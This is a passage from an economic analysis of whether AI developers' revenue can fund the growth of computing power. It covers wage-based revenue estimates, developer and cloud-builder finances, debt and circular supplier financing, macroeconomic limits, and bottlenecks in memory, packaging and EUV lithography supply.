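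Under a longer ban, the developer would have to pay for its research by selling weaker models or raising money from investors. The same would be true if it chose to keep its best models for internal use only. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to do this with future models, and that many no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. An unreleased model could still help its developer with research, so the software loop might carry on. But the developer might not get that help either. Dylan Patel said in August that OpenAI was not using Astra widely even inside the company.

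### If AI earned what workers earn

The largest estimates of future revenue start from wages. Dwarkesh Patel imagines a model that can do everything a software engineer does, and supposes that a gigawatt of compute could run about a million copies. If each earned $100,000 a year, as a white-collar worker might, the gigawatt would bring in $100 billion, or $100 million per megawatt. He found this "surprisingly low". It is less than twice the $60 million or more per megawatt that Dylan Patel thought Anthropic was already earning, yet Dwarkesh Patel considered the models of 2026 still far from doing a whole white-collar job. He expected a model that truly matched human workers to earn many hundreds of billions of dollars per gigawatt, partly because it could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times an office worker's 40.

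The sum multiplies a million new workers by the wage that people earned before those workers arrived. Dylan Patel objected that software engineers would cost less if there were a million more of them. Employers fill their most valuable jobs first, so each additional engineer works on something a little less valuable than the last. Employers won't pay $100,000 for one engineer when another will do the same work for less, so pay falls for all of them, including those in the most valuable jobs. Competing firms can also all make software more cheaply, so its price falls, and an hour of programming brings in less money even if the programmer is as productive as before.

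How far wages fall depends on how much more work employers want when wages drop. The table uses an invented economy with 100 million white-collar workers, who each earn $100,000 before AI arrives and all keep working afterwards. Each gigawatt adds a million AI workers that are as good as the people and earn the same wage. In the three right-hand columns, employers want 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent more work for each 1 per cent fall in the wage.

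| Gigawatts of AI workers | Revenue if wages never fell | Response of 0.5 | Response of 1 | Response of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.0tn | $0.83tn | $0.91tn | $0.95tn |
| 100 | $10tn | $2.5tn | $5.0tn | $7.1tn |
| 400 | $40tn | $1.6tn | $8.0tn | $17.9tn |

The first 10 gigawatts earn nearly as much as Dwarkesh Patel's calculation implies. With 100 gigawatts, the wage falls to between $25,000 and $71,000. With 400 gigawatts and the weakest response, it falls to $4,000, and AI companies earn less in total than with 100. They would stop adding capacity long before that, because at Dylan Patel's prices a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year to rent, or $10,000 to $15,000 for each AI worker.

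Competition could bring the price down to that level sooner. If several developers sold equally good AI workers, each could win customers by undercutting the others, until the price barely covered the compute. A gigawatt would then earn little more than it cost, even if the people it replaced used to earn $100 billion. The savings would go to employers and their customers.

The table leaves out three reasons demand might grow. AI workers might make the whole economy richer. They might do things no one would have paid a person to do, such as reading every scientific paper for each patient in a hospital. They might also become better than the people they replaced. This last possibility matters most for the loop, because if model quality stayed fixed, four times as much compute would bring in only about two and a half times as much revenue, even with the strongest response in the table. For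 revenue to keep pace with compute, each new generation of models has to do work that the previous one could not.

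## Whether AI revenue can pay for the computing power

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all of its spending, while OpenAI's covered about half. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. It then lost $567 million in the third, after renting $5 billion of compute on short contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third, based on figures in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Those losses exclude OpenAI's share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. In August, Dylan Patel mentioned a belief that OpenAI might turn a profit in the third quarter, which is a reason to treat his other projections with some caution.

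*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in Anthropic's first stock-market filing. A net loss can include items that have little to do with selling AI, so the operating result is a better guide to whether sales cover costs.

Together, the two companies took in $27 billion in the third quarter and spent about $38 billion on operations, so the loop did not pay for itself, although Anthropic's part came close. Cunningham and colleagues also find that outside investment, not current revenue, pays for most of what AI developers spend. Even a developer that breaks even has paid only for the compute it already rents, which somebody else has usually paid to build.

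### Who pays for a new gigawatt

A developer pays rent as it uses the chips, but the builder of a data centre pays for nearly everything before the first customer arrives. Dylan Patel puts the servers and networking for one gigawatt at $40 billion to $50 billion, and the rent at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At the midpoints, the builder needs 3.6 years of rent to recover the equipment cost, not counting the building, electricity or interest. A developer can therefore break even while the builder still has tens of billions of dollars to recover.

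Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus in the United States costs about $41 billion, including buildings and power supply. The gigawatt covers all the power the site draws, about a sixth of which goes to cooling and other overheads. For each gigawatt that reaches the computing equipment, his figures come to about $49 billion, including $34 billion for the equipment itself. That equipment cost is still well below Patel's range.

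Developers such as OpenAI rent computing power from large technology companies, which either build data centres or lease them from specialists. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance says this is because data-centre landlords want tenants who are certain to pay, and the developers are start-ups. The large technology companies' capital spending, the money they put into lasting assets such as chips and buildings, is the largest source of funds for the build-out. The table compares this spending with their free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending.

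| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | $170bn | +$18.6bn |
| Meta | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn |

The spending plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, and the cash flows from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. The four companies together spent over $210 billion in the quarter, about $26 billion more than the cash their businesses generated, so those businesses still covered most of the build-out. One-off events affected the quarter's figures. Microsoft spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine. But free cash flow is clearly falling. Amazon's twelve-month total went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and the credit-rating agency S&P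 expects six of the largest builders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

Amazon's cloud division nevertheless made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the same quarter. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it is used, but the company has to pay for it upfront. A fast-growing cloud company can therefore report healthy profits for years while running out of cash to build with.

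Much of these companies' cash comes from advertising, online shopping, office software and ordinary cloud services. This money comes from outside the loop, as investors' money does. Meta paid for its data centres with advertising revenue long before anyone knew whether AI would earn the money back.

The companies borrow the rest. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* reports that the five largest cloud builders issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. It also reports that they passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom* estimates that cash covers about 60 per cent of the 2026 build-out, bonds 22 per cent, and private credit and separate companies the remaining 18 per cent.

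Each separate company typically owns one data centre. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes how investors put up some of the money and private lenders the rest. The technology company takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent repays the loans. Most of the debt stays off the technology company's accounts, even though the company has promised to pay rent for years. S&P, as cited by Chicago Booth, counts about $675 billion in leases that the large cloud companies have signed but not yet started, on top of their reported debts.

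### A developer with 5 gigawatts

The following example uses Dylan Patel's figures to illustrate how fast a developer could grow on its own revenue. It does not describe any real company's accounts.

A developer has 5 gigawatts of compute and uses 40 per cent of it, or 2 gigawatts, for paying customers. Each of those 2 gigawatts earns $50 billion a year, so revenue is $100 billion. Rent on all 5 gigawatts, at $12.5 billion each, is $62.5 billion. That leaves $37.5 billion before staff, taxes and other costs.

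| What it does with the $37.5 billion | Cost per gigawatt | Additional compute | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents at the current price | $12.5bn a year | 3 gigawatts | 60% |
| Rents at twice the price | $25bn a year | 1.5 gigawatts | 30% |
| Buys the equipment | $45bn, once | 0.8 gigawatts | 17% |

Buying looks worst only because the table covers a single year. The developer would own the equipment afterwards and would save $12.5 billion of rent a year on each gigawatt. The second row assumes that the original 5 gigawatts stay on their old contracts. If the rent on those doubled too, the bill would be $125 billion and the developer would lose money. (Prices that high exist. Dylan Patel says that SpaceX, which had built data centres without first finding tenants, rented some of its compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 billion to $40 billion a gigawatt.)

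The result depends heavily on revenue per gigawatt. At $40 billion, which is roughly what Anthropic seems to earn, the surplus falls to $17.5 billion and growth at the current rent falls to 28 per cent. At $31.25 billion there is no surplus. To triple its compute in a year, the developer would need to earn about $94 billion for each gigawatt that serves customers. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly tripled their compute during 2026, so even with the example's favourable figures they would have needed a lot of outside funding.

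### Why a profitable developer still borrows

Each additional gigawatt in the example earns $20 billion and costs $12.5 billion to rent, if the developer divides it between customers and research in the same way. A developer that stops at 3 more gigawatts gives up $7.5 billion for every further gigawatt it could have found customers for. Borrowing a year's rent at 8.5 per cent would cost only about $1 billion in interest. Dwarkesh Patel says in the August interview that a company in this position would never limit its spending to what it earns.

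Borrowing is therefore weak evidence that a loop is failing. A useful test is whether the developer would have money left over if it stopped growing. The developer in the example would have $37.5 billion a year left over. Based on its third-quarter figures, OpenAI would keep losing money unless it also cut its research, and then it might lose customers to a rival with a better model.

The risk for a healthy developer is committing to rent computing power before it has the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic's amended filing listed $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to Rijo. That is eleven years of revenue at the October 2026 run rate. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) calculates that the company's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on compute. Anthropic can survive some disappointments, since only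 Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves among companies outside banking at the end of June. But it would still owe rent on the computing power it had committed to if its revenue permanently stopped growing.

### Moving compute from customers to research

A developer can also choose to earn less now. Suppose the one in the example cuts the share of its computing power that serves customers from 40 to 30 per cent. Research and training gain half a gigawatt straight away, but revenue falls to $75 billion and the surplus to $12.5 billion, enough to rent only 1 more gigawatt. After that expansion, research and training have 70 per cent of 6 gigawatts, or 4.2. If the developer had kept the customers' share at 40 per cent, they would have 60 per cent of 8 gigawatts, or 4.8.

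At the current rent, the quickest way to get more research compute is to sell more to customers and reinvest the revenue. When additional compute is expensive, selling less to customers leaves more for research. If the developer has to buy equipment at $45 billion a gigawatt, it ends up with 3.7 gigawatts for research with the smaller customer share and 3.5 with the larger. Selling less also leaves more for research if the developer has the money but no one has chips to sell.

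Dylan Patel expects this shift for a different reason. He thinks developers' executives and boards believe better models will earn far more later than customers would pay today. Dwarkesh Patel asked how shareholders would react. If a developer with 20 gigawatts moved another tenth of that capacity to research, it would give up $200 billion of revenue, at $100 billion a gigawatt.

According to Dylan Patel, the shift had already begun by August. Anthropic was adding more compute each month, but its revenue was growing more slowly than earlier in the year, so he concluded that more of the new compute was going to research. But weaker demand would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic's slowdown in the following months makes that explanation more plausible.

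### Lending against revenue that does not exist yet

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion that lenders have since provided for the plan, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

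The largest deal pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company set up only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips. Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders of the largest part of that $30 billion charge 5.75 per cent interest. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such promise and are repaid last, and they charge 8.5 per cent.

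Other lenders provided $15.2 billion to build five data centres for the plan. Google will cover some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings on Anthropic's behalf, fails to pay.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. The evidence supports this for a developer whose revenue is multiplying and whose suppliers are rich. It is weaker evidence that lenders trust AI revenue alone, because most of the TPU lenders were relying on Broadcom as well as Anthropic. Only the holders of the $4.5 billion took the risk without Broadcom's support.

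OpenAI's Sam Altman met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that investors would rather increase spending about tenfold at a time, in stages like those Shulman described. Each stage adds a delay to the loop.

### When suppliers fund their own customers

Broadcom gains when Anthropic buys more TPUs, so its guarantee helps finance its own sales. Other suppliers invest directly in their customers. Critics call this circular financing because the supplier's money comes back as revenue.

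Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns $10 billion of the developer's shares, but nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. If the developer then uses the chips to earn $5 billion a year from the public, the investment has only let it buy chips that it would otherwise have saved up for and bought later. If it earns only $500 million a year, the chipmaker has in effect swapped its chips for shares in a failing company, and its sales figures greatly overstated demand.

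The chipmaker's accounts look the same in both cases for the first year. The difference is in what outsiders pay, though this can also be misleading for a while if they are start-ups spending investors' money.

Chicago Booth reports that in September 2025 Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, agreeing to buy any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell between then and early 2032. If other customers rent the capacity, Nvidia pays nothing, and its promise will only have made it easier for CoreWeave to borrow. If they don't, Nvidia will have to pay CoreWeave for the use of chips that Nvidia itself made.

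Such promises are least reliable when lenders most need them. Broadcom's ability to pay depends on selling AI chips, and if Anthropic defaults, the most likely cause is a fall in demand for AI, which would also hurt Broadcom. Used chips would also sell for little if several developers failed together. Chicago Booth compares Broadcom to the bond insurers of the 2000s, which had guaranteed so much similar debt that they could not pay when it defaulted together in the financial crisis.

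Demand for Anthropic's products is probably real rather than an appearance created by circular financing, since the company earned $17 billion from customers in one quarter, most of it for actual use. OpenAI is harder to judge. It also has real customers, but its revenue stopped rising in the autumn while its investors were still covering about half of its costs.

### The sceptics, and what happened in 2026

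In September 2025 Deutsche Bank warned that the AI boom could not last unless technology spending went "parabolic", which it thought highly unlikely (Edwards, 2025, *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes 'parabolic'*). A year later, Fitzgerald's four companies were spending 84 per cent more, so the bank was wrong about the spending. Sceptics have better arguments for doubting that the spending will pay for itself.

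AI sales lag far behind investment. Conard cites an Allianz Research calculation that puts the gap between growth in AI investment and growth in AI sales at nearly 46 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the telecoms bust of 2001. Chips also lose value much faster than the fibre-optic cable of that period, so the revenue has to arrive sooner. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that Arun, an early critic of how data centres raise money, still worries about how few companies the lending depends on. He is less worried than before about large debts falling due all at once, because builders have begun to sell bonds.

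The best argument that AI revenue can pay for the computing power is how fast that revenue is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in more than five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year before. Over the same period, Google's cloud revenue doubled, Microsoft's cloud business grew by 48 per cent and Amazon's grew by 39 per cent. Between the second and third quarters, the two developers' revenue rose by about half, while the four builders' capital spending rose by 22 per cent. If both had kept growing at those rates, the developers' revenue would have matched the four builders' total capital spending in about two and a half years. It doesn't need to match that spending, because the builders also serve other customers and the equipment lasts for several years.

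OpenAI has already fallen short of that pace, after a flat autumn. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that AI had no paying customers, but it doesn't settle whether there will be enough of them to pay for the data centres now being built. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judge the risks to the wider economy as moderate and think the boom will last only if AI companies meet high expectations for their earnings.

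A crash would probably interrupt the loop rather than end it. In Chicago Booth's stress test, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of their value, but lenders lose only $60 billion to $140 billion, and most of that falls on private-credit funds, not banks. The chips and buildings would remain, as the fibre networks of the 1990s did after many of their first owners failed. New owners could run AI models cheaply on the existing chips, but money for the next round of chips would be much harder to raise.

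### What the borrowing does to everyone else

Dylan Patel's firm projects about $11 trillion of capital spending on AI from 2024 to 2029, with $6 trillion coming from companies' own cash and $5 trillion or more from credit. Patel says the companies want to borrow that much because they expect each dollar of compute to earn far more than the interest.

Savers can lend to a data-centre builder, a government, a supermarket chain or a family buying a house. If data-centre builders offer a higher return, the other borrowers have to match it or go without the money. Meta has recently borrowed at 5 to 6 per cent. Dylan Patel guesses that it would happily pay 8 per cent, though he admits he has no firm basis for the number.

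If interest rates rose by 2.5 percentage points, a builder would pay about $1.1 billion more a year to finance $45 billion of equipment, which is less than a tenth of the rent it can charge. The same increase on a $400,000 mortgage would cost $10,000 a year. Higher rates would therefore deter house buyers and ordinary companies from borrowing long before they stopped a data centre with a tenant like Anthropic from being built.

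Higher interest rates would hurt governments too. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the United States spends about 20 per cent of its tax revenue on interest, and that this would rise to 25 per cent within five years if rates went up by one percentage point. It would exceed 40 per cent if rates rose by five points, or 60 per cent once new borrowing is counted. He thinks the United States could cope by taxing its data centres, but that countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria, which collect little tax and often have to renew their debts, would be in much more trouble. He says some 40 countries defaulted in the 1980s after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to fight inflation.

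*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data-centre construction had so far raised American output by only about 0.3 per cent, largely because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the increase was 0.6 per cent. Because the economy was already at full employment, the central bank would respond to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which slow house-building. People who lose from this can vote, and Dylan Patel expects political resistance to keep AI investment below the level that economics alone would suggest.

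### The size of the world economy

*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) collects forecasts that large technology companies will spend about 3 per cent of American output a year on capital from 2027 to 2029. Slok wrote it for Apollo, an investment firm that is itself a big lender to AI projects. Telecoms investment peaked at 1.2 per cent of output in 2000, and housing investment at 6.6 per cent in 2005. The United States has therefore had a larger investment boom than this one, although it did not last long.

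AI spending could not keep growing at recent rates for long. Dylan Patel expects world capital spending on AI to reach about $2 trillion in 2027. If it then tripled every year, it would reach $54 trillion after three years and $162 trillion after four, while the whole world now produces a little over $100 trillion a year. Even if the world economy grew by 5 per cent a year, AI spending would still pass world output in the fourth year. If spending doubled each year, it would pass today's world output after six years.

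Spending would have to slow down well before that, because people also need food, housing and everything else. Dwarkesh Patel considered a case where the industry adds 100 gigawatts a year by 2030. The computing equipment would cost $5 trillion. Builders would also have to start on the power plants and buildings for later years, bringing the total to $7 trillion to $10 trillion, or nearly a tenth of the world economy. If it all went to the United States, it would equal a quarter to a third of the current American economy. The size of this spending made him begin to think Dylan Patel was right about the politics.

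Compute can grow faster than spending for as long as chips improve. Dylan Patel estimates that the newest chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. But once AI investment reaches the largest share of economic output that people will tolerate, whether 5 or 20 per cent, it can grow only as fast as output. AI revenue faces the same limit, because customers can't keep spending more than they produce. For AI spending to keep tripling every year once it reaches that limit, the world economy would have to triple every year too.

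## Whether more money produces more chips

When AI companies spend more on chips, chip output and chip prices usually both rise. How much each rises depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. This elasticity is low over one year, because a fab that already runs day and night can't produce much more, but it is higher over five years, because companies have time to build new fabs.

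Spending is price multiplied by quantity. If the elasticity of supply is e, 1 per cent more spending buys about e/(1 + e) per cent more chips, and the rest goes on higher prices. The table uses invented elasticities to show what happens when buyers double their spending.

| Time to respond | Elasticity of supply | Rise in the number of chips | Rise in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 100% |
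| One year | ⅓ | 19% | 68% |
| Five years | 4 | 74% | 15% |

With the one-year value, 10 per cent more spending buys about 2.5 per cent more chips. The earlier invented example used the same figure for full fabs, which cut the strength of the revenue–compute loop from 1.2 to 0.3. With the five-year value, 10 per cent more spending buys about 8 per cent more chips, and the loop's strength would be 0.96, just under the threshold of 1.

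The memory market in 2026 closely resembles the one-year row. In March, Dylan Patel said that the price of ordinary memory had roughly tripled, adding about $100 to the cost of an iPhone's memory. Memory makers couldn't produce much more because they had nowhere to put additional machines. AI companies got more memory by outbidding phone makers. Smartphone sales had already fallen from 1.4 billion a year to about 1.1 billion, and Patel's firm expected 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027.

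AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that move data very quickly. A wafer of this memory holds a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI takes up wafer space that could have produced three or four gigabytes for other uses. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. At that share, if the price of memory doubled, the components for the same number of chips would cost 63 per cent more.

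TSMC has mostly rationed its chips instead of raising prices. According to Patel, when Google asked for more than it had ordered for 2026, TSMC offered 5 to 10 per cent extra. TSMC may be growing less restrained. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who thought the company was using its bargaining power more openly in October, when its revenue was on course to grow 44 per cent over the year.

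Low prices at TSMC don't make compute cheap for AI developers, because whoever holds the chips can charge more for compute. SpaceX, for example, rented it out at two or three times the usual rate. That money goes to data centre owners, who don't build fabs.

### One gigawatt, traced back to the mirrors

A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 231,000 wafers, mostly for memory and the rest for processors, or logic. Epoch AI identifies packaging, the step that joins the finished pieces together, as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. It also found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers.

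TSMC's packaging lines could handle 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. This nearly fivefold increase shows that supply can respond strongly to demand when the work is fairly simple. The 12 per cent figure also means that AI chips had plenty of room to take logic fab capacity from phones and computers. Patel thought almost none of this room was left by March 2026. That would be a very fast change, but the newest AI chips all compete for the 3-nanometre process, and his firm expected Nvidia alone to take more than 70 per cent of it by 2027.

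He expects the shortage to keep moving to whatever takes longest to expand. In 2026 and 2027 that is clean rooms, the dust-free halls where fabs put their machines. By 2028 or 2029 it is EUV machines.

A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 layers of lithography, 20 of which are printed by an EUV machine. A gigawatt of chips needs 55,000 of these wafers, or 1.1 million EUV passes. The memory and the remaining logic wafers bring the total to about 2 million. One machine processes some 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year. Producing a gigawatt of chips every year therefore takes about three and a half EUV machines, which together cost roughly $1.2 billion.

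By Patel's count, the world had 250 to 300 EUV lithography machines in early 2026. He expected ASML to make about 70 that year, 80 the next and a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce enough each year to use 200 gigawatts of power. Some are needed to make chips for phones, computers and cars, so the real limit is lower.

Each machine contains about 18 mirrors. Zeiss, the most important supplier, builds them up from many extremely thin layers, and a flaw in a layer or in the curve of the glass can ruin the image. Seventy machines a year need only about 1,260 mirrors, so the work is closer to craft than to mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it. It then takes many months just for ASML to assemble the machine in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer in several planes,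 and reassemble and retest it.

| What the buyer needs | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Chips from a fab with spare room | 4 months from logic wafer to shipment |
| A clean room | 1–2 years |
| A complete fab | 2–3 years |
| Substantial new memory capacity | Until late 2027 or 2028 |
| More EUV machines than ASML plans to make | Probably until 2029, unless ASML expands again |

The first row comes from Epoch AI and the next three from Patel. The last is an inference from what ASML told investors in October 2026. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that these increases will not fully meet demand in either year, and that the company is looking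 for ways to expand further.

If those increases applied equally to EUV machines, output would rise from 70 in 2026 to 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028. ASML would then pass Patel's 2030 forecast two years early. He had repeated that forecast as recently as August.

TSMC's plans have changed just as fast. By July 2026 it had raised its estimate of the equipment it needed for the year to 1.9 times the figure from the end of 2025 (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply*, 2026). The company was building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad. In June its chairman, C.C. Wei, said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

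### Six billion dollars of fab, a trillion dollars of revenue

The strongest case that this shortage can't last is Dwarkesh Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He used an AI model to calculate, from SemiAnalysis's figures, that the chipmaking tools needed to produce a gigawatt of chips every year cost $3 billion to $4 billion. He put the total at $6 billion with clean rooms and buildings included, and assumed that each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year.

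The fab produces five gigawatts of chips over five years. The first gigawatt earns money for five years, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years, or $1.5 trillion. Even if other companies in the chain took half of that revenue, the remainder would be more than a hundred times the cost of the fab.

Dylan Patel agreed with the general point but said the sum leaves out the running costs, the data centre, the power supply and the installation. Dwarkesh Patel added the AI developer's research to the list. The $100 billion figure is also high, since Dylan Patel had just put Anthropic's best at $50 billion. Even that applies only to the chips that serve customers. The next table makes these corrections one at a time, using his estimates that customers get 40 per cent of a developer's compute and that a gigawatt rents for about $12.5 billion a year.

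| Five years of production | At $50bn per gigawatt | At $100bn per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Each year's chips all start work on 1 January | $750bn | $1,500bn |
| Chips arrive evenly through the year | $625bn | $1,250bn |
| Only 40 per cent serve customers | $250bn | $500bn |
| After rent on all the chips | $94bn | $344bn |

The rent pays for the chips, so it already includes the costs and profits of the fab, Nvidia and the data centre. The revenue left after rent has to cover the developer's staff, taxes and other costs. The claim of a trillion dollars does not hold at $50 billion per gigawatt, and it holds at $100 billion only if nearly all the chips serve customers. But $94 billion is still about 16 times the cost of the fab.

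The five years also start when the fab opens. If they start at the decision to build it, and construction takes two years, only three years of production remain and the surplus falls to $34 billion or $124 billion. At $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt, roughly what Anthropic seems to earn from the chips that serve its customers, the surplus is about $16 billion. The project looks like a good but risky investment at today's revenue. Its returns would be astonishing only if revenue per gigawatt kept rising while the amount of compute multiplied.

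The $6 billion is also useless unless buyers spend about $225 billion over the five years on servers and networking to put the fab's chips to use. Much of that is profit for Nvidia and other suppliers, but buyers still have to fund it.

### Why high returns don't bring fabs at once

Memory makers lost money in 2023. For three or four years they had built no new fabs, because memory was cheap and plentiful. According to Dylan Patel, when AI developers began to need far more memory, prices took about a year to react, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building. A fab takes many years to earn back its cost, so an owner who builds at the top of a boom may spend most of those years in a glut. TSMC is cautious for the same reason. Patel says it would rather reserve capacity for ordinary processors than for most AI chips, because sales of ordinary processors grow more slowly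 but more steadily.

The owner of a fab also gets little of the gain if AI earns far more than expected, but is left with an empty building if it earns far less. Most of the gain goes to developers, their customers and Nvidia. Patel says ASML has never raised its prices faster than its machines improved, even though he thinks a buyer could resell a $400 million EUV machine for over $1 billion.

Orders also shrink and slow down as they pass along the supply chain. Patel says that developers know they need a certain amount, Nvidia builds a little less, and each supplier after that cuts the number again. There are five steps from the developer to Zeiss, through the cloud company, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. If each step passed on 90 per cent of the growth in demand, Zeiss would prepare for only 59 per cent of the original growth. Suppliers have some reason to discount what they hear, since customers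 in a shortage often order more than they need in the hope of getting enough.

Suppliers do eventually learn that demand has grown. Patel says that in March, Zeiss didn't think it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year. By August it did, and he thought even that was too few. ASML's October plans suggest that suppliers are now responding faster than he expected, although developers could see this demand a year or two earlier.

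The companies also have to expand together. ASML's supply chain has over ten thousand suppliers. If Zeiss doubled its output of mirrors but the California factory that makes the light source did not expand, ASML could build no more machines than before. Those machines are also useless to a fab without a clean room, as processors are without memory. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice-president at TSMC, described the company's suppliers as unprepared for the growth it needs.

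Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI developers don't pay for all this themselves. Dylan Patel agreed that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would help, if someone did the same for every other company in the chain. But he didn't expect it to happen in 2026, 2027 or 2028, because money is short. He expected developers to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, compared with $2 trillion of capital spending by the whole industry.

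That is a weak explanation, since $10 billion is half a per cent of $2 trillion. Ownership seems a better explanation. If Anthropic paid for more mirrors, ASML would put them in machines for TSMC, Samsung and others, and many of the resulting chips would go to OpenAI. A developer would have to sign contracts with every company from Zeiss to Nvidia to be sure of getting what it paid for.

### Paying suppliers to build sooner

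Nvidia has come closest to doing this. It placed orders with TSMC that it could not cancel, and may have paid deposits, well before Google and Amazon realised how many chips they would want. By March 2026 it had about $90 billion in long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers.

Such contracts mainly decide who gets the chips. They add to the total only if they persuade a supplier to build something it would not otherwise have built. There are signs that this is happening. Wei says that TSMC now plans capacity jointly with its customers and their customers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B*). ASML's customers want to secure machines for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). A toolmaker with orders four years ahead takes much less risk when it expands.

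Buying a share of the supplier is a more direct method, and it has worked before. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23 per cent of ASML and helped pay for its research, including EUV development. ASML later bought nearly a quarter of Zeiss's semiconductor business and contributed to its research and factories. Both deals took years to produce more or better machines.

Dylan Patel suggests a purely financial version, in which an investor pays ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV machines in two years, then sells that right once everyone else notices the shortage. He doubts that ASML would agree. ASML would learn from the trade how much its customers were willing to pay, but the trade alone would not produce any more machines.

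A company can also save time by buying an existing fab, as Micron did from a Taiwanese maker of older kinds of chip. Dwarkesh Patel wondered whether AI developers could have chips made in older fabs that don't need EUV. Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but that the chips would be much worse than their number of calculations per second suggests. Large models run on many chips at once, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. With some models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about 20 times as much work as its previous generation, although their rated speed is only two or three times as high and the manufacturing process is much the same. Chips made with older processes could include some of those improvements but not all.

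Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has the most ambitious plan. He wants to build a "Terafab" that would process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. With the mix of wafers that Rubin chips need, that would be enough for about 52 gigawatts of chips a year. The Terafab would need about 180 EUV machines, over two and a half years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate.

Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two, and would get faster with practice. He is much more doubtful about the manufacturing process, which depends on knowledge that TSMC has built up over decades and even Intel and Samsung have struggled to match. If Terafab succeeded, the owner of an AI developer would also own a fab, and could keep the fab's profits and chips. But Terafab would compete with TSMC for ASML's machines, so until ASML makes more of them, much of Terafab's output would come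 at the expense of other fabs.

### How fast compute is growing

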